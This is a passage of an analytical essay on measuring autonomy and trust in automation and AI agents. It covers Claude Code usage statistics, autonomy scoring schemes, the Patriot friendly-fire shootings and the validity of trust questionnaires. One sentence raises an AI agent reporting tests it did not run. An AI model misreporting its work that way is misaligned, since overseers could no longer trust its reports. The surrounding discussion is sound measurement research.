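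Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes the overly optimistic predictions of older fan-out models to this mixture of robot capability and human attention. He measured the two separately, and in three experiments his model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older ones.

Robot researchers have long used neglect time to work out how much of an operator's time is free for other tasks, as in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005). But Crandall (2009) warns that neglect time and interaction time alone are not enough. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) recommend also measuring mission success, operator behavior, how well person and machine collaborate, and the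 operator's condition, including workload, fatigue and awareness. They admit that their laboratory had tended to choose popular measures that were easy to collect.

### California's disengagement reports

Counting how often a person has to take over seems simpler than timing attention. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" annually. The former rule in the *California Code of Regulations* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

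Test drivers had to judge when safety required them to take over, and their employers could give them different instructions. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over only when a collision seems likely, and they do so 10 times. The other tells its drivers to take over whenever children are near the road, and they do so 200 times. The second company's takeover rate is 20 times as high, although its cars are no less capable and its testing is probably safer. A company could also lower its rate by testing on quiet roads, where it would learn less. The count also excludes dangerous manoeuvres that a tired driver fails to notice.

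California has now dropped these reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had opposed expanding them and argued for measures more closely connected to safety.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 and is phasing them in. The rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Immobilisation reports cover cars with no driver aboard. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the exact duties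 depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

These measures should be easier to interpret, and the mileage lets the state calculate rates. But counting failures still requires a diagnosis. If a driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist's path, someone has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was being careful. A sensor can record hard braking without that decision, but how often it happens also depends on traffic and on how the company has tuned the brakes.

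### How long people let a coding agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies similar measures to Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. A "turn" lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users have to approve each action by default, but can switch on automatic approval.

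| Measure | From | To | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | Little change | An influx of new users, who allow less freedom |
| 99.9th percentile turn (only one turn in 1,000 is longer) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) | Model speed, harder tasks |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (new users) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Default settings, tiredness with clicking |
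| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (new users) | About 9% (experienced users) | Harder tasks, fewer approvals beforehand |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Choice of tasks, a better product |

The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Gradual adoption of each new model could also have smoothed the curve. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

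Model speed affects turn length. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, the faster mode would finish it in 18 minutes. Measured by turn length, the agent would look less autonomous even though it did the same work without help.

Experienced users use automatic approval more, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupt the agent more, which suggests less. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen and may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start.

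Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

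Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements because it gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests. Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample. Nearly half of the sample is software engineering, and all of it comes from one company's models.

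Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the model and other factors, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or about 41% in total. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use.

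### Autonomy granted and capability

Usage records show how much freedom people give an agent, which may be less than it could handle. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's February study cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had already released a successor by then, and current models probably have much longer horizons.

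Anthropic contrasts the five hours a person would need with the roughly 42 minutes its agent ran in the 99.9th percentile turn, and suggests that people allow models less autonomy than the models can handle. But an agent might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, so they only weakly support its conclusion. The fall in staff interventions is better evidence, because success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

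A time horizon doesn't show how much freedom an agent should have, either. METR's tests involve no human help and no real consequences, and a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon. An authority that needed 99 successes in 100 would have to consider much shorter tasks. The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose and how quickly their human experts work.

### Reading the code

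Inspectors can assess some kinds of autonomy before an agent runs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the software that connects a language model to its tools and users. It scores two aspects of impact, actions and environment, and three of oversight. Each aspect has three levels, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

| Attribute | Least autonomy | Most autonomy | Agreement between raters |
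|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Interactions with no set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

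Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for AI agents. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64. Agreement was lowest on actions, arguably the most important attribute for safety, partly because developers can add custom tools that the framework's settings don't reveal.

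Code inspection takes few resources and doesn't require running a possibly dangerous agent. The resulting score doesn't depend on model speed, the day's tasks or the operator's fatigue. But it also stays the same if the developer swaps in a far more capable model, and inspection misses behaviour that appears only in use.

An agent's settings can also misrepresent its autonomy. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult the user asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay. An agent with the lowest autonomy score for human involvement can therefore work alone while the user is away. Observability scores have a different problem, because deleting an agent's logs would raise its autonomy score without changing anything it does.

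### Counting tasks and consultations

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculate autonomy from an agent's record of its tasks. Some tasks come from outside, and the agent creates others as it breaks its goals into steps. For some tasks it consults a person or another system before continuing. The measure has three formulas:

- initiative rate (IR) = tasks the agent created / all tasks
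- consultation rate (CR) = tasks that required consultation / all tasks
- autonomy score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1

If an agent created 15 of its 20 tasks and consulted someone on 4, its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.20. With equal weights, its autonomy score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.775.

Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. They varied the agents' instructions across five levels based on Feng and colleagues' roles, ranging from one where the user made every decision to one where the agents worked alone. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83. This suggests that the instructions changed behaviour less than the researchers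 intended, or that the score was not sensitive enough to the changes.

Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant link for the factory or wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. The results are consistent with that, but a score that measured autonomy badly could also be weakly linked to cost. The simulated user approved every request, so the runs couldn't show whether consultation improves decisions.

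The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. Suppose two agents each receive three goals, do the same work and consult the user on three tasks. The first creates one subtask per goal, for six tasks in all, so its initiative rate, consultation rate and score are all 0.5. The second creates nine subtasks per goal, for 30 tasks in all, so its initiative rate is 0.9, its consultation rate is 0.1 and its score is 0.9. The drone company could raise its score by having the software log every turn round a branch as a separate task. Before comparing scores, the authority would have to define what counts as a task and check that every applicant's logs follow the definition.

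## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance: three different things

Operators who distrust a drone step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Takeover records therefore partly reflect trust, but they can't measure it, because operators also step in out of habit or boredom. To measure trust, researchers have to separate it from the quality of the system and from how the operator uses the system.

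*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats *trust* as an attitude that a person can have towards a machine or another person. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, and it can change with the task and the conditions. For example, software that finds 95 of every 100 cracks at noon but 70 in low sun is more trustworthy at noon. *Reliance* is an action, in which the operator accepts the system's output or leaves the system in charge.

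Lee and See found that researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the vulnerable position a person ends up in. To separate these, they borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Suppose a drone operator believes that the software found nearly every crack last month. She feels confident that it will do so today, which is trust. She then plans to skip the recheck and does skip it, and this last step is reliance.

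A popular definition from research on organisations places trust one step later, at the intention. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, a driver's attitude is that the car's navigation system will probably get them there on time, and the intention is to follow its route. Questionnaire writers have to choose which to measure, because people can hold one without the other. The drone operator might expect the software to catch every crack and still be unwilling to leave its work unchecked, because her employer dismisses people who miss one.

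### Trust without reliance, and the reverse

An operator with five drones and hundreds of photographs may accept the software's results without trusting them because there is no time to check. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still fly by hand to stay in practice. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts a system and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See review a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In other experiments, operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the automation and high confidence in themselves. Two drone operators with the same trust score could therefore behave differently if one thinks she is better than the software at spotting cracks.

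People tend to rely on automation they trust, so a trust score has some predictive value. But predicting reliance also requires asking operators how confident they are in their own skill and recording how busy they are.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge one another's trustworthiness by three qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person placing the trust, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Lee and See adapted these qualities for machines, which have no goodwill or principles of their own.

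| In a person | In a machine | What a scale might ask drone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does and how well it has done it | How often does the software miss a crack in low sun? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether that suits the situation | Do you understand why it marks an insulator as cracked? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did the designers intend it for this type of line? |

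Operators seem able to distinguish the three bases of trust. In an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust on three scales that roughly matched these bases. Changes in how well the plant ran affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault mainly affected the process ratings. A single total score would have hidden this difference. Operators in such experiments also distinguished between parts of the plant: a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A scale that measures trust in "the drones" as a whole misses such distinctions, since an operator may trust the steering but doubt the crack detection.

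Trust in a machine can also come before any evidence of its performance. Psychologists found that trust in close relationships starts with predictability and ends with faith. Lee and See describe an experiment in which trust in automation developed in the opposite order, because participants had read what the automation was for and started with high faith in its purpose. A good brochure might likewise lead people to give the drone company a high trust score before the first flight.

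Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015) covers 127 studies and traces variation in trust to three sources. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with automation. A single measurement combines all three. To separate them, the company would have to measure its operators' trust before their first flight and again after they had seen the drones fail, recording the conditions each time. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods, the influence of disposition fades as people gain experience.

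A trusting disposition is not necessarily dangerous. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though they say this needs more research. An authority that screened out trusting operators might therefore lose people who are better at detecting failures.

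Learned trust is also harder to interpret because operators who don't use a system learn little about it. Two operators might start with nearly the same trust, one with barely enough to use the software and the other with slightly too little. The first sees it work and trusts it more, while the second never sees it work. A later difference in their scores may therefore be weak evidence about the software.

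### Why trust should match the system

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness on each task. Lee and See use *overtrust* for trust that exceeds the system's capability and *distrust* for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead people to accept the system's output when it is wrong, and distrust can lead them to reject it when it is right.

A company can raise trust by improving its drones or by advertising them, and a trust score doesn't show which caused the increase. If the software misses a third of cracks, an operator who rates it 2 out of 5 for trust is probably safer than one who rates it 5. But low trust causes problems when the drones are good. *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA paper by Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, warns that an operator who supervises many drones without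 enough trust may feel compelled to keep checking the raw data, which divides attention, adds to workload and worsens performance.

Trust can also be wrong in each case even when it is right on average. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person distinguishes between levels of capability in their trust, and "specificity" for how closely that trust follows particular functions and moments. An operator who rates their trust in the crack detection 4 out of 5 both at noon and in low sun has poor specificity, even if 4 would be a fair score for the whole day.

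Good calibration does not prevent every error. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes time that other drones need, it may be sensible to accept its results, even if that means missing an occasional crack. A missed crack alone doesn't show that the operator trusted the software too much.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the human factors involved. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of why its operators had not been more vigilant.

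Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. But the Army gained confidence in it after using it in 1991 against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which are too fast for a person to approve each step. Crews then learned a culture of "trusting the system without question", a phrase quoted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). They believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

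Their trust was largely justified against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. They had less reason to trust it to tell aircraft from missiles. A series of operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never included this information.

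Such errors mattered more because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days in which the nine missiles arrived. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In an attack by 900 missiles, with the same error rate and number of friendly flights, fewer than 1 warning in 200 would be wrong. The same software could therefore deserve an operator's trust in one war and not in another. In the actual war, two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

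A trust questionnaire given to the crews before the invasion would probably have produced high scores. An officer who compared those scores with Patriot's record against missiles might have concluded that the crews' trust was well calibrated. To find the mismatch, someone would have had to ask a narrower question, such as how sure the crews were that a track labelled as a missile was one, and compare their answers with the test results.

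The second shooting is harder to explain by trust. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without a further decision. They were relying on it less, and probably trusted it less too. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer did not know, or forgot in the heat of the moment, that making the launchers ready would cause the system to fire. A low trust score from him would not have revealed this problem, but a test of whether he understood the modes might have.

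The shootings had causes other than misplaced trust. The Board reported that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" and that Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. Hawley traces the crews' trust itself to decisions developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Persuading crews to trust the system less would not have changed the software or the identification equipment.

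After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This order ended reliance on the automatic mode, regardless of how the crews felt about it. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the new rule risked the opposite error of failing to fire at a real threat. No more missiles came during the campaign, so the rule was never tested.

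### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would object that the Patriot crews did not trust their system, because trust is possible only towards someone who could betray it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while reliance alone can only be disappointed. A man who starts his lunch break whenever a neighbour walks past his window may be disappointed if she stays at home one day, but he has no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock and didn't, he could feel betrayed. A drone makes no promises, so on this view its operator can rely on it but cannot trust it. These philosophers use "reliance" for counting on something, as well as for the action.

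The objection also covers supervision, because on Baier's view people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. An operator who watches five drones, ready to veto their actions, would not be trusting them even if they were people. Mayer and colleagues would disagree that monitoring rules out trust, but their definition also requires the trusted party to seem to act with a will of its own. Some philosophers think a weaker kind of trust can apply to machines. Ess describes an account by Mariarosaria Taddeo that applies to artificial agents, though Taddeo accepts that it covers only a limited sense of "trust".

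Researchers can reply that the attitude they measure is real, and that their findings stay the same even if a philosopher prefers to call it "confidence". This attitude falls after faults, recovers gradually and helps predict whether people will use the automation. Lee and See report an experiment in which some participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, while others could hand it to what they thought was a colleague but was actually the same controller. Trust developed similarly in both groups and dropped quickly when the pump's performance declined.

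This reply works well for questions about performance, but less well for questions about integrity or deception. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that integrity and benevolence transfer least cleanly from people to machines, yet some trust questionnaires ask about them. Operators who agree that "the drone is deceptive" might mean different things: that its display is misleading, that the manufacturer hides faults, or that the drone has bad intentions. An operator who finds the question absurd may just tick the middle box.

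A questionnaire would be clearer if it covered each possibility separately, with questions that do not require anyone to decide whether a machine can have intentions. For example, investigators could ask respondents whether the display ever shows a drone as healthy when it is not, and compare the answers with the logs. For an AI agent that writes its own reports, they could ask whether the agent ever reports tests that it did not run.

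Questions about honesty also make sense when they concern the people responsible for the machine, who can betray an operator in Baier's full sense. A questionnaire could ask operators whether they would expect to hear about a fault that the developers had found in testing. Patriot crews might well have mistakenly said yes.

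## Trust questionnaires: what they ask and what they measure

The drone company's 4.2 out of 5 came from a questionnaire, as most published measurements of trust do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found that researchers used scales they had written themselves more often than any single published scale. Many of these home-made scales consisted of one question about how much the person trusts the system. Such a question takes seconds to answer, but its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

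The most popular published questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury produced in 2000, which has more than 1,400 citations. It is short, and because it refers only to "the system", researchers can use it for an autopilot, a chatbot or a drone. Its popularity probably owes more to this convenience than to the evidence behind it, which was limited for many years.

### Where the twelve statements came from

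*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis for the US Army, describes how Jian and colleagues collected words for trust and distrust and had participants rate how closely each word related to each idea. Words close to trust were nearly always far from distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. They then grouped similar words and derived the 12 statements from the groups.

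Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single score, a researcher subtracts each negative rating from 8 and averages all 12 ratings. An operator who rates every negative statement 2 and every positive one 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

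George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, which reviews questionnaires about robots and automation, gives the scale 46% because its development met six of 13 criteria. Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. Their participants rated words, but the finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues did not explain how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested them. The reviewers also noticed that the groups of words behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people, which may be why an operator has to rate whether a drone is "deceptive" or "has integrity".

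### Do scores follow the quality of the system?

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the scale with AI. They published their hypotheses before collecting data and showed 1,485 American adults two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it worked badly. In the videos of systems working badly, the car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot stated that the sky is brown.

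| Video | Average of the seven positive items | Average of the five negative items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, dangerous driving | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The difference between good and bad systems accounted for 45% of the variation in scores on the positive items and 41% on the negative ones. These are large effects, but the test was easy, because almost any question about trust would distinguish a chatbot that gives the right colour for the sky from one that doesn't. The aviation authority needs to know whether scores would also distinguish software that finds 95 of every 100 cracks from software that finds 85.

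*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making*, a study of a weather-risk aid for aviation, gives some reason for doubt. Scores on the scale averaged 4.02 with baseline support, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. They rose from baseline to moderate support but barely changed from moderate to high, although the aid had become more accurate. The participants may not have noticed the greater accuracy, in which case their trust really was the same.

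In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) used written stories instead of videos. In one, an AI assistant helps the reader choose a phone plan. Some participants read that the last plan it recommended had poor reception and too little data, while others read that it had put sponsored plans first without saying so. Both failings lowered trust scores substantially compared with stories about a good assistant, so the scale responds to dishonesty as well as to poor performance.

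McGrath and colleagues also found that trust scores, together with a few other facts about participants, explained at least 70% of the variation in their intention to use the system. This is less impressive than it sounds because participants rated "I can trust the AI assistant" and then, about the same story, "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is nearly the same question. Participants also never had to follow a recommendation and face the consequences.

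The scores also partly reflect the person giving them. Among participants who read about a good self-driving car, trust scores correlated at 0.67 with a general tendency to trust machines. Two groups of operators could therefore give the same good drones different scores because one group tends to trust machines more. The scores had little to do with a tendency to trust other people. This is reassuring because the scale borrows much of its language from human relationships.

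Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original scale biases answers towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The weather-aid study found no abnormal skew in its own scores. But a skew check tests only the shape of the distribution, so it would not detect the bias if the wording raised everyone's answer by half a point.

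### Is distrust the low end of trust?

Researchers use factor analysis to work out how many different things a questionnaire measures, by looking for answers that rise and fall together. Suppose a school test mixes algebra and spelling. Pupils who get one algebra question right tend to get the others right, but their algebra marks are less useful for predicting their spelling marks. Someone who saw only the marks for each question could infer that the test measures two abilities, and these inferred abilities are the factors.

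Wright and colleagues applied the method to 503 completed copies of Jian's scale from 91 people in six Army experiments with autonomous vehicles. They first reversed the negative items so that a high number always meant a favourable view. Ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, and ratings of "deceptive" and "underhanded" at 0.76. But ratings of "underhanded" correlated at only 0.35 with ratings of whether the system provides security. The positive items formed one factor and the negative items another, and the two factors together accounted for about 72% of the variation. Spain and colleagues had found the same division in 2008 with 60 students.

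Scharowski and colleagues tested a one-factor model and a two-factor model by comparing the correlations each implied with those in the actual answers. On one index of mismatch, where the usual limit is 0.08, the one-factor model scored 0.085 and the two-factor model scored 0.051. On a stricter index with a limit of 0.06, they scored 0.157 and 0.103. Two factors describe the answers much better than one, but still not very well.

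The correlation between trust and distrust scores in this experiment was −0.70, weaker than Jian's −0.95. The two figures measure different things because Jian's participants rated words, and words can be opposites even when the feelings they describe can occur together. People would rate "smile" as close to happiness and far from sadness, yet a parent at a wedding can be both happy and sad. The −0.95 correlation is therefore not good evidence about whether one person can trust and distrust the same machine.

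Even −0.70 probably overstates how strongly trust and distrust are opposed, because half the videos showed terrible systems that lowered trust and raised distrust at once. Among people who watched systems of the same quality, the correlation is about −0.5, based on a rough calculation from the published figures.

Scharowski and colleagues argue that scoring the positive and negative items separately provides useful information. Suppose a new drone operator has no opinion yet and rates all 12 statements 2. An experienced operator has seen the drones do some things very well and others very badly, and averages 5 on the positive items and 6.2 on the negative ones. Both have a combined score of about 3.7, but the new operator needs experience with the drones, while the experienced one has specific complaints the company should hear.

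Their example is a person who relies on a chatbot for poems but always checks its scientific references, which they describe as high trust combined with high distrust. It could equally be trust in one function and distrust in another. Two short questionnaires, one for poems and one for references, would capture that without a second dimension for distrust.

The more serious objection is that the wording may create the second factor. The five distrust items are all worded negatively and come first, while the trust items are all worded positively. Some people misread negative statements or hurry past them, and others tend to tick high numbers whatever the statement. Either habit would make answers to the negative items correlate with one another even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. Researchers have found such false factors in questionnaires about software usability and the look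 of websites. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think theory justifies separating trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and could not rule out the wording as the cause.

Scharowski and colleagues cite participants' reported emotions as further evidence. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the second correlation would be −0.41. But a habit of ticking high numbers would push both correlations upwards and could produce the same pattern. A better test would add statements such as "I am not confident in the system". Distrust would look like a separate attitude if the answers followed the trust items, while the wording would be the more likely explanation if they followed the distrust items.

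Before analyzing the Army data, Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires in which at least three of the five negative items had the same rating as at least four of the seven positive ones, because they considered such answers contradictory. Careless respondents answer this way, but so would someone who both trusts and distrusts a system, or a newcomer who neither trusts nor distrusts it. Wright and colleagues may therefore have excluded some of the people whose existence is in dispute.

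Wright and colleagues also tested whether scoring trust and distrust separately is more informative than using a single score. In their experiment, 20 people identified threats with an AI agent's help. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning than when the agent filled them in itself (p < 0.01). With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant (p < 0.06), and distrust did not change significantly. Trust and distrust did follow different patterns across the four versions of the agent, but mostly because one rose when the other fell, as would be expected if they were opposites.

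Researchers still disagree about whether to combine the trust and distrust items into one score. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against it, while McGrath and colleagues average all 12 items and consider the result a sound measure of trust. Reporting separate trust and distrust scores is safer, because readers can combine them later but can't recover them from a published total. Researchers have not settled whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust.

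### A short form for use during a task

Answering 12 statements would interrupt an operator who is supervising five drones, so researchers usually hand out the scale after the task. By then the operator may have forgotten how much their trust fell when a drone clipped a branch. McGrath and colleagues therefore picked the three statements that performed best across their first two studies. Respondents rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The weakest of the original 12 statements was "I am familiar with the system". It correlated at most 0.39 with the rest of the scale, which is unsurprising because people can be familiar with a machine they distrust.

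They then gave the long form to some participants and the short form to others, using the phone-plan stories.

| Assistant in the story | Average on 12 items | Average on 3 items |
|---|---|---|
| Performed badly | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Performed well | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Favoured sponsors | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Favoured nobody | 4.79 | 5.30 |

Both forms separated good assistants from bad ones, and the short form did so by a wider margin. It also detected the favouritism, although none of its statements mentions honesty. A low score on the short form indicates that something is wrong, but not whether the assistant is incompetent or biased.

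These results support using the short form to detect changes in trust. They are weaker evidence for using it during a task, because participants read a story and answered once, with nothing else to do. An operator who answers the same three questions every ten minutes may start repeating their previous answers to get back to work.

### When two trust scales disagree

In 2017, Chancey and colleagues published another trust scale, adapted from an older questionnaire to fit the three bases of trust that Lee and See described: performance, process and purpose. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) used data from earlier experiments to check whether this scale and Jian's measure the same thing. A multilevel analysis separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers over time,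 which matters when participants fill in a questionnaire repeatedly.

Yamani and colleagues found that Jian's and Chancey's trust scales are only weakly related. Jian's scale divided into trust and distrust, and Chancey's into performance, process and purpose. They suggest that researchers might use both to capture different characteristics of trust.

This makes it hard to combine results from different studies. If one team finds with Jian's scale that explanations raise trust, and another finds with Chancey's that they don't, both may be right about different attitudes. A review that pooled the two results as "trust" would average barely related measures. An authority that accepted either scale would also let applicants choose whichever gave them the better result.

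Studies that name the same scale may not use the same questions. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the questionnaires they borrow, and their own study replaced "the system" with "the AI". Sometimes there is a good reason for the change. In *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing gestures, some participants in a trial run thought "the system" meant the stage set rather than the hand or robot in the video, so the researchers wrote "arm" instead. But "is deceptive" may suggest something different about an arm than about a drone. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

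### Choosing a scale by its purpose

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes several alternative questionnaires. Schaefer's scale measures trust in robots, and respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a given way instead of rating their own attitude. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust covers moral qualities as well as performance. Körber's scale includes questions about the developers' intentions. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs.

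| Scale | Items | Likely use for the drone company |
|---|---|---|
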